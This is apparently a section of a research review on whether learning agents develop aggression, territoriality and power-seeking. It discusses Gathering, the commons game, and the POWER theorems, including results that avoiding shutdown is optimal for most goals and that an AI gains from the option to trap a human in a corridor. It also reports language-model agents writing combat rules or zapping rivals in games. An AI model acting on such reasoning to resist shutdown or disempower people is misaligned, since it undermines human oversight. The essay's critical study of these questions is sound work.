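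With 0.5 apples per step, tagging raises the shooter's discounted return for any discount factor above about 0.945. At 0.9 it would not, even if the rival never came back, because all the shooter's gains come at least ten steps later and are discounted to about a third of their value or less. With one apple per step, both agents already collect as fast as they can, so the shooter gains nothing from a rival's absence.

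The example leaves out that the rival can shoot back. In Gathering, both agents learn to aim, and each must account for the risk of being tagged.

### A dilemma between policies

Leibo and colleagues were studying more than aggression. Game theorists usually model a conflict between private and common interest as a single choice to cooperate or defect. In games like Gathering, which Leibo and colleagues called sequential social dilemmas, an agent cooperates or defects through a long series of actions that it has to learn how to carry out.

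The definition reuses T, R, S and P from Chicken, with cooperating in place of dove and defecting in place of hawk. Each letter now stands for the total discounted reward that a policy earns. The game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if players are tempted to defect by greed (T > R), fear (P > S) or both. Chicken Coop fails the condition 2R > T + S.

To fill in the payoff table for Gathering, the researchers used policies trained with plentiful apples and short removals as cooperators, and policies trained with scarce apples and long removals as defectors. They then matched these policies against one another at each level of scarcity and removal time and averaged the rewards. When the resulting game was a social dilemma, it was usually a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both greed and fear are motives to defect. Greed is the temptation to remove the rival and take all the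 apples. Fear is the motive to shoot in case the rival does. A peaceful agent gets no apples against an aggressive one, while two aggressive agents tend to take turns tagging each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents that attack each other collect fewer apples than two that leave each other alone. They also don't form a dominance relationship, because neither consistently yields. Gathering therefore provides direct evidence about aggression but only indirect evidence about dominance hierarchies.

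The definition has since become a standard tool. *SocialJax (2025)*, a suite of test environments, extends it to any number of players by comparing what cooperators and defectors earn as the number of cooperators changes.

### Foresight, experience and network size

In Wolfpack, which has no weapon, two agents (the wolves) chase a third player (the prey). When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are that close. Cooperation means hunting together, and defection is measured by how often a wolf captures the prey alone. The wolves hunted together more when the bonus for a joint capture was larger and when the set distance was greater. Some wolves found each other first and then chased the prey, while others found the prey and waited for their partner before capturing it.

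Leibo and colleagues then changed the agents and kept the games the same. More far-sighted agents, those with a higher discount factor, defected more in both games. The researchers explained the Gathering result by noting that tagging brings a benefit only later, as the example illustrates. When apples were very abundant, even far-sighted agents did not learn to attack. The researchers did not offer a similar explanation for why far-sighted wolves hunted alone.

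Storing more experience had the opposite effect. A deep Q-learning agent keeps a record of recent steps and learns from samples of it. When Leibo and colleagues enlarged the record from 100,000 steps to a million, agents attacked less in Gathering and hunted together more in Wolfpack. They argued that in Gathering, more experience with an opponent improves an agent's dodging more than its aim. In Wolfpack, more experience gives the wolves more chances to learn to coordinate.

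Agents with larger networks fired more in Gathering, but in Wolfpack they made fewer captures alone. Leibo and colleagues proposed that a larger network makes the harder behaviour in each game easier to learn, and that the harder behaviour is hostile in Gathering and cooperative in Wolfpack. An agent in Gathering can collect apples while almost ignoring the other agent, but to tag it, the agent must track a moving target and line up a shot. In Wolfpack, hunting as a pair is harder than hunting alone because a wolf must adjust to where its partner is.

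This account fits both results, but the experiments did not measure difficulty separately and compared only two network sizes in two games. If it is right, small networks were more peaceful in Gathering partly because they were bad at fighting. Their peacefulness would then be weak evidence against the middle claim, that ordinary training tends to produce power-seeking agents, because they may have failed to find an advantage rather than passed it up. The account also gives no reason to expect aggression to keep growing with capability. Once an agent can easily learn both behaviours, its choice depends on which one earns more reward.

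The press concentrated on Gathering. Business Standard called it chilling that "more intelligent agents" attacked more often, although it also reported the cooperation in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues had encouraged the comparison by writing that network size could stand for cognitive capacity, but a few dozen extra units are a poor measure of intelligence. *Deepmind discovers the prisoners dilemma* (2017), a post on Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems blog, objected that the outcome obviously depends on the game. The post swapped the two results, attributing the added cooperation to Gathering. It also overlooked the new finding that a larger network pushed behaviour in opposite directions in the two games. Both games can have the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, so the payoffs alone would not have predicted this.

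### Whether tagging is a way of seeking power

The beam does for a Gathering agent roughly what the button did for Russell's coffee robot. It disables someone who stands between the agent and its reward, and using it takes little time. Tagging is therefore strictly instrumental. Agents learned it for the apples it let them collect later, and they used it more when they looked further ahead. Aggression did not develop when there were more apples than both agents could collect, though an agent that valued fighting for its own sake might have fired even then.

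The Gathering result is better evidence than Chicken Coop that aggression can emerge without being rewarded directly. It does not settle LeCun's claim that instrumental subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in objectives, because all the agents tagged others only as a means of getting apples. Researchers could test the claim by adding a second group that earns a bonus for each tag and comparing how many apples each group gives up to tag others.

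The experiment supports the middle claim less well, because its designers arranged most of what made tagging worthwhile. They rewarded both agents for collecting the same apples. If one collected apples and the other pears, neither would gain by removing the other. The rival also produces no apples and can only take them, so an agent loses nothing useful by removing it. And the designers supplied the weapon as one of eight actions, so an agent acting at random would fire it within its first few steps. A robot that had to discover or build a way to disable others would face a much harder learning problem.

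When apples were plentiful, the agents coexisted peacefully. Under scarcity, an agent earned more reward by having the apples to itself than by sharing them, though in the Prisoner's Dilemma cases both agents would still have earned more from mutual restraint than from mutual attack. They were poorly equipped to reach mutual restraint because their policies depended only on what they could see at that moment, so an agent could not remember who had fired earlier and respond the same way. People who play a Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly can keep the peace by doing this. The fighting between these agents therefore shows little about what agents with a memory would do.

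It is also unclear whether the agents would stay aggressive once aggression stopped being useful. To calculate the payoffs, Leibo and colleagues placed policies trained under scarcity in richer worlds, where they could have seen whether the shooting continued. But they reported the agents' rewards there, not how often they fired. Generalisation was a problem in other work too. In their survey *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Wong, Bäck and colleagues concluded that many of the field's computational studies rely on unrealistic assumptions or do not generalise to other settings.

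### Later games with a beam

Many later games kept an unrewarded beam but added more players, which weakens the reason to use it. In the illustrative example, the shooter gets only part of the tagged agent's share because all the remaining agents divide it equally. Without discounting, spending ten steps on tagging is then worthwhile only if the removal lasts for more than ten times as many steps as there are rivals, so more than 10 steps with one rival, 40 with four and 90 with nine. A shooter standing closest to the freed apples would get more than an equal share of them, so a shorter removal would be enough.

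Tagging can relieve a shortage as well as exploit it. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) describes HarvestPatch, a game in which a tagged player is out for 50 steps and tagging doesn't directly change anyone's score. Players can use the tagging beam to reduce the number of players harvesting apples, which makes the dilemma less severe. In commons games with many agents, keeping others out can protect a patch from overuse.

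Attacks become more costly when the rival does useful work. In CleanUp-Lite, a small game for two agents, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and cleaning earns nothing. A zap disables the other agent for five rounds, and during that time it cannot clean. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, trained agents that estimate how well the other is doing by imagining themselves in its place. A cooperative policy tries to raise this estimate along with the agent's own reward, and a defecting policy tries to lower it. The table gives the average number of zaps over the whole of training:

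| Agent and partner | Attempted zaps | Successful zaps |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative agent with a copy of itself | 11,000 | 3,300 |
| Cooperative agent with a PPO agent | 31,000 | 6,000 |
| Agent that switches to defecting when its partner defects, with a PPO agent | 60,000 | 12,000 |

The last row is not evidence of instrumental aggression, because the defecting policy's training objective includes harming its partner. The middle row is more informative, since the cooperative policy had no such objective and still zapped more against an unfamiliar kind of partner. But the runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 18,000 attempts. The benefit of the zapping is also doubtful. The PPO agent cleaned somewhat more when it faced the switching agent, but the pair's total reward was highest on average when the PPO agent's partner only cooperated.

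How much agents conflict depends on their learning rule as well as on scarcity and self-interested rewards. *In Trust We Survive* (2026) tested agents on a grid where, as in Gathering, they earned points only for what they harvested themselves. Agents trained with emergent trust learning had consistently fewer conflicts than the baseline agents because they learned to back off from areas under strain. These conflicts arose when agents crowded into the same area, which is milder than tagging.

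Language models have now played Gathering indirectly. Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to write a program controlling all ten agents in a larger version of the game. Each model saw the results, revised its program and repeated this three times. In one condition it saw only the average reward per agent. In the other it also saw measures of efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace, though it was still told to maximize reward per agent.

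A representative program from the reward-only condition gave each agent a strip of the map and added elaborate rules for combat. Agents fired their beams whenever one more hit would remove a rival, and chased wounded rivals up to eight cells away. A program from the other condition assigned every cell to the agent that could reach it soonest and never fired the beam. Gallego judged that combat wasted actions, but average efficiency hardly differed between the two conditions. Gemini's programs averaged 4.58 and 4.59 apples per step, and Claude's averaged 3.47 and 3.53.

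The peaceful program is weak evidence of how rivals with separate interests would behave. All ten agents ran the same code, and the model's task was to raise their average reward, so a victim's loss counted as much as an attacker's gain. This shared goal also makes the combat rules surprising. They may reflect the prompt, which described the game as a social dilemma, explained the beam and supplied functions for aiming it, or what the models had learned about games from human text.

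In *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), language models control the agents directly, one step at a time, and each agent scores only its own points. The models read in the harvest game's instructions that a zap sends its target away for 12 steps and that nobody gains or loses points by it. Some agents zapped without any training in the game. In a sample log from a team of five copies of GPT-6-Sol, by step 10 one agent had carried out a plan to zap another, and by step 40 it had seen two of the others fire. Guo and colleagues do not report how often this happened across teams, so the log is evidence only that it can happen.

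A Claude Opus 5.5 agent playing with four other models targeted the rival that was stripping most of the trees, and wrote in its notes that "Zapping E once or twice did not stop it." A zap gains the shooter little, partly because the removal is so short. If five agents share equally, removing one rival for 12 steps benefits the shooter only if zapping takes up fewer than three steps of its collecting time, leaving aside the time the target needs to walk back.

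## The commons game: territory, exclusion and inequality

In Gathering, apples grew back on a fixed schedule, so a rival could deprive an agent only of the apples the rival ate. A rival is a bigger threat if overeating stops apples from growing back at all. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) describes a game of this kind built at DeepMind. A common-pool resource, such as a fishery, is hard to keep anyone out of, and whatever one user takes leaves less for the rest. The game adds a place that keeps yielding reward to whoever controls it.

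### A stock that can run out

Twelve agents move around a gridworld and earn 1 point for each apple. The chance that an apple grows back on an empty spot depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it:

| Apples within two squares | Chance of regrowth per step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 or 2 | 1% |
| 3 or 4 | 5% |
| 5 or more | 10% |

Once the agents strip a patch, it stays bare for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. Each agent can fire a beam five squares wide, and one hit removes the target for 25 steps. As in Gathering, a hit changes nobody's score, and the agents learn by deep Q-learning with small networks.

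An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably. Company makes restraint less worthwhile, as an example with a patch that is not in the paper shows. Suppose one apple remains, with six empty spots within two squares of it. An agent that eats the apple gets 1 point and kills the patch. An agent that leaves it can expect 0.06 new apples per step, and if it picks each one as it appears, this income is worth 5.9 points at a discount factor of 0.99. But a rival may come along and eat the last apple:

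| Chance per step that a rival eats the last apple | Value of leaving it | Better policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.9 | leave it |
| 1% | 3.0 | leave it |
| 5% | 0.9 | eat it |
| 10% | 0.5 | eat it |

Restraint is no longer worthwhile once the chance exceeds about 4.7%. An agent can use the beam to win disputed apples and also to keep rivals away, which lowers this chance and can make it worthwhile to let its patch grow.

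### Three phases of learning

Rewards to individual agents say little about the state of the group, so Perolat and colleagues tracked four group measures:

- Efficiency is the number of apples that the whole group collects per step.
- Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. It is 1 if all agents earn the same and about 0.08 if one agent of the twelve gets everything.
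- Sustainability is the average step at which agents collect their apples. A steady harvest scores about 500, and one that stops halfway through the episode scores about 250.
- Peace is the average number of agents in play, so its maximum is 12.

The peace metric is based only on removals, so a rival that has learned to stay out of a guarded patch counts as at peace even though the guard has excluded it.

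For roughly the first 900 episodes, apples stayed plentiful. The agents began by wandering at random, then learned to head for the densest patches. Tagging brought them no benefit, so they soon stopped doing it and peace rose. Any inclination to dominate therefore developed later.

The agents then became so good at harvesting that the stock of apples collapsed, leaving the map bare by about step 500 of an episode. At the low point, the agents collected less than half as many apples as they had when acting at random.

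Recovery began after about 1,500 episodes, when agents learned to tag rivals during severe apple shortages and take what those rivals would have eaten. They gradually began tagging each other when apples were more abundant too. Peace fell steadily, while efficiency and sustainability rose to slightly above their original levels. Perolat and colleagues attribute these gains to fewer agents harvesting at any one time, which reduced pressure on the stock. The tagging had to continue because tagged agents return to the game. For example, keeping an average of eight agents in play instead of twelve takes 160 hits per episode.

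Later papers describe this last phase differently. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (Caftory, Zemach and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that learn to balance immediate reward against preserving the commons. *Gossip Agents* (2026) attributes the recovery to the exclusion of competitors rather than to voluntary restraint. The original experiments support the exclusion explanation. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents often exhausted the apples before the episode ended, and sustainability ended up considerably lower.

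The recovery also depends on the learning algorithm. Caftory and colleagues reproduced it with deep Q-learning, but their PPO agents never recovered from the collapse, however long they trained. They suggest that PPO learns only from recent experience, so once greedy harvesting has taken over, the agents no longer experience the benefits of a healthy stock. Deep Q-learning agents store older experience and can still learn from it.

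Stored experience may not be enough, though. In *Understanding the World to Solve Social Dilemmas using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ríos, Quijano and Giraldo (2023) trained pairs of agents on a single patch with slower regrowth. Agents trained with an algorithm that replays stored experience, as deep Q-learning does, kept exhausting the patch, and so did agents trained with PPO. These failures are weak evidence against the middle claim, because agents that kept exhausting the patch may never have learned what they could gain by controlling one.

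The agents that succeeded in this harsher game had a world model, a learned simulation of what will happen next. When only one apple was left, they waited for more to grow. Their world models also predicted attacks on the other agent. Ríos and colleagues take this as proof that the model understands the benefit of having fewer competitors. A few predicted scenes are weak evidence of understanding, but they do suggest that better foresight can lead an agent both to spare the apples and to attack its rival.

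### One armed agent, and four walled maps

Holding a territory takes more than tagging, because an agent has to keep others out of a particular place. To test whether an agent would learn to do this, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of twelve agents and repeated the experiment with different random seeds. The armed agent learned to occupy one part of the map and drive the others out. It moved over a smaller area than the unarmed agents and collected more apples. The apple stock generally stayed healthy inside its territory, while the other eleven agents depleted the rest of the map.

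This agent, the only one that could use force, held a patch and harvested there carefully. It did not try to clear the whole map, which would have been hard with one beam and eleven rivals who each returned 25 steps after being removed. Because the designers chose in advance which agent would have the advantage, the experiment cannot show which of several equal agents would become dominant.

Perolat and colleagues therefore armed all twelve agents and changed the map. In the basic version, walls enclosed four regions, each with a single entrance. A second version had the same kind of regions, but in one the apples grew closer together and grew back faster. A third added two more entrances to each region, and a fourth had no interior walls.

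Outcomes were more unequal where exclusion was easier. The first agent to learn how to keep others out could take most of the reward for a long time. To test whether such a lead lasted, the researchers picked the agent that had earned most in the first 1,000 episodes of a run and followed it through the rest of training. The later episodes are the informative ones, because an agent picked this way will look successful in the first 1,000 even if it was only lucky. The leader's advantage faded on the basic map, but on the map with one rich region the other agents never caught up. With extra entrances or no walls, being first brought no advantage.

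Results from the equal map suggest that a head start in learning is not enough to keep an agent ahead, because the others learn too. To stay ahead, an agent seems to have needed an advantage the others could not copy, in this case a better region provided by the designers. A richer territory might also help its holder defend it, but the experiment did not separate that effect from the benefit of a richer harvest.

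Walls do not always lead to private territories. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, a suite of test games from 2021, includes a harvest map with single-entrance rooms. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes the ideal behaviour there as capturing a room, after which an agent has reason not to overharvest and can hold its territory indefinitely. That is the designers' account of a good strategy, and ordinary training may not find it. *SocialJax* reports what PPO agents earned on similar maps:

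| How much an agent values another's apple, relative to its own | Open map | Single-entrance rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 67 | 71 |
| A quarter as much | 70 | 191 |
| Equally | 420 | 338 |

Purely self-interested agents did almost as badly with rooms as without them. When agents gave some weight to one another's harvest, the rooms helped them a great deal in preserving the stock, even though that concern made no difference on the open map.

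### What tagging earned, and for whom

Perolat and colleagues also compared the rewards of policies that tag and policies that don't, in groups of twelve with every possible mix of the two. After 3,000 episodes of training, a tagger received more reward than a non-tagger whatever the mix. An agent choosing between the two policies should therefore always tag, and if all twelve choose this way, the whole group becomes taggers. Yet the group's average reward was highest with seven non-taggers and five taggers.

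The best mix still contained five taggers because the non-taggers had not learned to limit their harvesting, and taggers were needed to reduce the number of agents harvesting. The comparison covers only policies that training had produced, so a group in which everyone harvested with restraint might have done better than any of these mixes.

Once a group had more than five non-taggers, each additional agent that gave up tagging raised the remaining taggers' earnings and lowered those of the other non-taggers. This is probably because the taggers faced one fewer opponent who could tag them, while the non-taggers had one more competitor in the unguarded part of the map.

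### Whether a territory is power

Controlling a territory is closer to what people usually mean by power than winning Chicken Coop is, because it secures a stream of future reward. Before it gets that reward, an agent has to spend time guarding the territory and leave some apples to grow. The agents earned reward from apples and not from holding territory, so territory was valuable only as a means of getting apples.

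However, it was a means to only one goal, which all twelve agents shared, just as both agents in Gathering wanted the same apples.

The designers again supplied the weapon, and the strongest inequality appeared on maps they built to make exclusion easy. A defender of the middle claim can fairly answer that real resources often have entrances too, and that providing a weapon is different from providing a reason to use it. The paper also mentions that people have divided both real fisheries and laboratory versions of the commons game into territories. But the results support only a conditional claim, because the agents learned to exclude others where this was easy and well rewarded, and no agent gained a lasting lead where it was difficult. Since the agents were still learning throughout, the runs also don't show whether a territorial agent would keep guarding its patch after guarding stopped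 being rewarded.

The learners in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (2021) saved the stock without exclusion. They could all observe the same signal from their environment, with no change to their rewards and no way to send messages. The distribution of rewards also stayed highly fair, whereas territories can increase inequality. Perolat and colleagues' agents had no such signal to coordinate with.

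### Trade and tolerated theft

The same kind of learner can also learn to trade. In *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Garbus and Pollack (2023) placed four PPO agents in a gridworld with fruit on one side and greens on the other. An agent earns 0.1 points for each step it eats one kind of food, and 1 point if it eats both. It can pick food up and put it down, but it has no weapon and no built-in way to trade. At night it loses up to 10 points per step unless it stays near a campfire in the centre, so it has time to gather only one kind of food during the day.

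The agents waited by the fire for about 55,000 rounds of training before they began to exchange food. In four of the five main trials they formed two pairs, and the partners in each pair stood a square apart, put down half a unit each and changed places. Each swap was worth about 4.5 points to an agent. The distance between partners protected them from being cheated by each other. When the researchers took control of an agent and tried to grab food without giving any in return, its partner took back the offer every time. But outsiders managed to steal from seven of the eight pairs.

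In the fifth trial, one agent gathered both foods for itself, which left three to trade. The pink agent, which had plenty of greens, put some down away from the fire and traded with the blue agent while the orange one went to collect them. Garbus and Pollack compare this to tolerated theft, in which an animal lets another take food that isn't worth defending. When they stopped pink from putting down these greens, orange stepped into the square that the other two needed for their exchange. Tolerated theft also appeared in three of ten further trials in which one food was more plentiful than the other.

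Trade depended on the designers' choices as much as exclusion did, and the campfire supported trade roughly as walls supported territory. When Garbus and Pollack reduced or removed the night penalty, the agents rarely returned what they received, and the exchange of food in pairs did not develop.

The orange agent obtained a concession using only the ability to move and pick things up, so its case is the harder one to explain for anyone who blames emergent coercion on the beam. But it may not have been applying pressure. The square it blocked was also where blue had just put down a piece of fruit, and an agent that heads for any unguarded food would have gone there too.

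## Gridworlds in which the agents' goals are drawn at random

In Gathering and the commons game, the designers rewarded every agent for eating the same apples, so the agents' goals already put them in conflict. Researchers can avoid this by picking goals at random and looking for what is useful for most of those goals. Turner and colleagues worked out the mathematics for a single agent in a paper first posted in 2019. In 2022, two researchers applied it to pairs of agents with unrelated goals.

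### Measuring power over many goals

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state (a situation the agent can be in, such as a position on a grid) as the average best value that an agent can get from there, taken over many possible reward functions. They write this measure as POWER:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

*R* is a reward function drawn from a chosen distribution, and E is the average over draws. V*(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward that an agent with this reward function can collect from state *s*. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in *s* now, because the agent has no control over where it already is. The factor in front turns the total into a per-step average. Without it, POWER would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

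In a small example of the formula, an agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to a junction with one exit, and the right path leads to a junction with three. Each exit leads to an end state where the agent stays forever and collects that state's reward at every step. The paths are equally long. Only the end states carry reward, and each one's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

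An agent one step away from an end state with reward *v* collects γv + γ²v + γ³v + …, which sums to γv/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves *v*. The POWER of a junction is therefore the average reward of the best end state it leads to. This is 0.5 with one end state and 0.75 with three, because the highest of *n* uniform draws averages *n*/(*n* + 1).

The right path is also the better choice for three quarters of reward functions, since each of the four end states is equally likely to be the best and three are on the right. Both figures are 0.75 because the rewards are drawn uniformly. If rewards came from another continuous distribution, the POWER of each junction would change, but the share of reward functions favouring the right would not.

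The argument also holds without random draws. Suppose a reward function assigns 0.9 to the only end state on the left and 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 to the three on the right. An agent with this goal goes left. But the four rewards can be arranged among the end states in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the 0.9 is on the right, so the agent goes right.

Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose the agent can reach the states on each side only by choosing that side at the fork, and the right side contains a copy of everything the left side offers. Then for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards favour going right as favour going left. This is what they mean by saying that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open.

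AI safety researchers are concerned with how the theorem applies to shutdown. A robot switched off for good is in a state it can't leave, like the lone end state on the left. For agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future, the theorem implies that avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions if the agent could settle in several other states instead. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, where the game ends when a ghost catches the player. Staying alive is optimal for most reward functions in the maze, even though most of them are nothing like the game's own score.

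In every environment with the right structure, this result supports the weak claim, that power is useful for most goals. It extends Russell's coffee robot example from one goal to a great many, and it involves no hormones or evolved drives.

Optimal policies do not always seek POWER. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one move leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The second move is still optimal for two thirds of reward functions, because an agent with one of those reward functions reaches its goal sooner that way and gains little from having more options.

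The theorem is also about a single agent acting alone. Turner and colleagues conjectured that far-sighted optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents. But they wrote that they did not yet formally understand whether, when or why agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others.

### A frozen human and a fast learner

Edouard Harris and Simon Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, looked for such conflict by putting two agents in the same gridworld, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI system. Each agent's reward function is drawn independently of the other's.

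Extending POWER to two agents is harder than it looks. The "best attainable value" for one agent depends on what the other does, and when both adapt to each other, there may be several stable outcomes, as in Chicken. Harris and Suo avoided the problem by optimising the agents in a fixed order:

1. They computed the human's best policy for each of many reward functions while the AI moved at random. This represents a person alone in nature, before anyone has built the AI.
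2. They froze the human's policies and computed the AI's best policy against each of them.
3. They let the two sets of policies run together and calculated both agents' POWER for every pair of positions.

They justified this order by assuming that a powerful AI would learn so much faster than people that people would seem to stand still by comparison.

The first world was an open three-by-three grid. The agents could pass through each other and share a cell, so neither could block the other. Yet the human had less POWER when the AI was in the centre, where it had the most moves, than when the AI was in a corner. Over all 81 pairs of positions, the correlation between the two agents' POWER was about −0.5. When both agents had the same reward function, the correlation was 1.

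Even when the agents' goals are unrelated, positions that are useful to one agent tend to be bad for the other. Harris and Suo call this pattern "instrumental misalignment-by-default". They also tested partly shared goals by giving the agents identical rewards in some draws and unrelated rewards in the rest. The correlation between the agents' POWER rose to zero only when the correlation between their rewards reached about 0.2. That threshold depends on how the goals are mixed.

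The second world was a maze with 31 open cells, giving 961 pairs of positions for the two agents. With short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1), the human's POWER in one position was 0.680 when the AI stood in a corridor and 0.653 when the AI stood at a junction, where it could move in more directions. Over the whole maze, the correlation between the two agents' POWER was −0.54. With far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99), both agents had more POWER near the centre of the maze than at its edges, and the correlation was −0.32.

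### Why the human loses when the AI has more moves

A simplified calculation, which is not in Harris and Suo's posts, suggests that the correlations for the short-sighted agents have a milder explanation than the AI working against the human.

At γ = 0.1, the next step accounts for 90% of an agent's POWER, so the calculation counts only that step. Each agent's reward depends on where both agents end up. The human chooses between two moves without knowing what the AI will do, so it picks the one with the better average over the AI's possible moves. The AI knows the human's policy and simply picks its own best outcome. With uniform random rewards, this gives:

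| Moves open to the AI | Human's POWER | AI's POWER |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

The AI gains from extra moves and the human loses, which produces a negative correlation. The human loses because it cannot predict the AI, not because the AI is trying to harm it. The AI's goal is unrelated to the human's, so each of the AI's moves is equally likely from the human's point of view, and the human would lose just as much if the AI chose its moves at random.

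The order of optimisation causes this disadvantage. If Harris and Suo had fixed the AI's policy first and optimised the human against it, the human could have anticipated the AI's moves, and the AI would have lost POWER whenever the human had more moves. The calculation also accounts for an asymmetry in their results. On both grids, the AI's POWER hardly depended on where the human stood, which they attribute to the AI being able to exploit a fixed and fully predictable opponent.

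The assumption that AI learns much faster than people may be right, but it means the model represents a world in which the AI is already dominant. The human never accounts for the AI being an agent with a goal, while the AI knows the human's full policy. The model doesn't cover two agents of similar ability that adapt to each other, like those in Chicken Coop or Gathering.

Harris and Suo always had the AI move at random while the human learned. They report that in early tests the AI's policy during this stage affected the results fairly strongly, and that a human who had learned beside a predictable AI tended to be easier to exploit later.

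### A blocked corridor

Harris and Suo then added one physical rule to the maze, that the two agents may not occupy the same cell. An agent in a corridor now blocks it. The rule changed the correlation between the agents' POWER in opposite directions for short-sighted and far-sighted agents:

| | Agents may share a cell | Agents may not share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| **Short-sighted (γ = 0.1)** | −0.54 | −0.45 |
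| **Far-sighted (γ = 0.99)** | −0.32 | −0.45 |

For short-sighted agents, the rule reduced the conflict. When the two agents stand side by side, each has one fewer move available and so has less POWER. Both therefore benefit from keeping apart, which offsets some of the conflict elsewhere.

For far-sighted agents, the conflict grew because of a dead-end corridor in the upper right of the maze. The human's POWER was much lower in two cells of this corridor when the AI was close enough to seal the exit, and the AI's POWER peaked in exactly those situations. In the case Harris and Suo show in detail, the AI is still two steps away from being able to block the human in.

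The AI thus gains from having the option to trap the human, but it would not necessarily use that option often. To block the corridor, the AI would also have to stay at its mouth. The fork example suggests why the option is still valuable. An AI near the exit can let the human leave or keep it inside, so it can bring about more lasting arrangements than an AI elsewhere in the maze. The best of a larger set of arrangements is better on average, just as the best of three end states is better on average than a single one. The AI would actually block the exit only under the few goals best served by a trapped human.

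Harris and Suo noticed that signs of the blocking option appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9. At lower values, the AI gained no visible POWER from being near the exit. They were surprised and suggested that others investigate how common such jumps are.

Some dependence on foresight is expected, since the coffee robot also pressed its button only above a certain discount factor. But that robot had a single goal, so a sharp switch is unsurprising. POWER is an average over many goals that should switch at different points, so it should change more gradually. Harris and Suo describe the jump as an anecdotal observation and do not show the data, so it is unclear how abrupt it was.

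Of the gridworlds so far, the blocked corridor comes closest to the worry about disempowerment. Confining the human became a valuable option even though the designers gave the AI no weapon and the two agents no common prize. However, this happened in one corner of one maze, and a maze without dead ends would have no such place to trap anyone. In the commons game, too, the agents' ability to keep others out depended on where the designers had put the entrances.

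### How random the goals were

Drawing goals at random removed the shared prize, but it introduced another source of conflict. Harris and Suo drew a separate reward for every *pair* of positions. An AI might value standing in the centre at 0.9 when the human is in one corner and at 0.1 when the human is one cell further along. Each agent's reward therefore depends on where the other stands. Harris and Suo note in a footnote that whenever one agent moves, the other faces a completely different set of rewards.

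In the versions where the agents can share a cell, all the conflict arises because each agent's reward depends on the other's position. If each agent's reward depended only on its own position, neither could affect the other, so the human's POWER would depend only on the human's cell and the AI's only on the AI's cell. The correlation over all pairs of positions would then be exactly zero, instead of −0.5 on the small grid and −0.54 and −0.32 in the maze.

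Letting an agent's reward depend on the other agents' positions is defensible because real goals often depend on what others do. A person who wants to build a house cares whether somebody else is using the site. But most goals that people give to machines don't depend on most of what others do. The coffee robot earns the same reward at the machine wherever the person in the building stands. A simple test would be to keep the rule against sharing cells but make each agent's reward depend only on its own position. Any remaining conflict would come from the agents getting in each other's way.

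Harris and Suo acknowledge that uniform random rewards are unrealistic, because real-world rewards are sparser and often follow power laws, in which a few outcomes are worth far more than the rest. They list testing other distributions as further work. They describe their evidence as a set of examples, not a systematic investigation. They ran hundreds of experiments but had room to discuss only a handful, so readers cannot tell how typical the reported correlations are. They believe that the misalignment is fairly robust, but add that it would be good news if they were wrong.

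Turner and colleagues have a better answer to the complaint about random goals, because their theorem covers every reward function, not just uniform draws. If a goal rewards only one of the four end states at the fork, the agent still goes right in three of the four possible arrangements. It is harder to predict what an agent will want from a count of arrangements, because people choose an AI system's reward with a purpose in mind. A designer who puts the highest reward on the lone end state on the left gets an agent that goes left, however many other arrangements would have sent it right.

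Turner and colleagues concede that some arrangements are more likely than others in practice, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They reply that it may still be hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking. LeCun and Russell disagreed about safeguards in much the same way, and the theorem does not resolve the disagreement. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) goes further in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, arguing that how an agent would behave under rearranged values reveals little about how it will behave under its own.

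### Optimal policies and learned ones

Both studies describe optimal policies, which trained agents seldom have. Harris and Suo's figures give the value of each position to an agent that plays perfectly for its goal, not how often an AI walked to the corridor and shut the human in. When Harris and Suo write that an agent "prefers" or "disfavors" a position, they mean that the position has higher or lower POWER on average over many goals. Each agent pursued only the reward function it was given, not POWER itself.

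Turner and colleagues cautioned that agents in most real tasks also see only part of their surroundings. They still expected their main conclusions to generalise, because RL researchers are trying to bring learned policies closer to optimal ones. Turner has since called the focus on optimal policies misguided, though he still finds the theorems informative about agents that choose actions for their consequences. A later extension also covers some trained agents.

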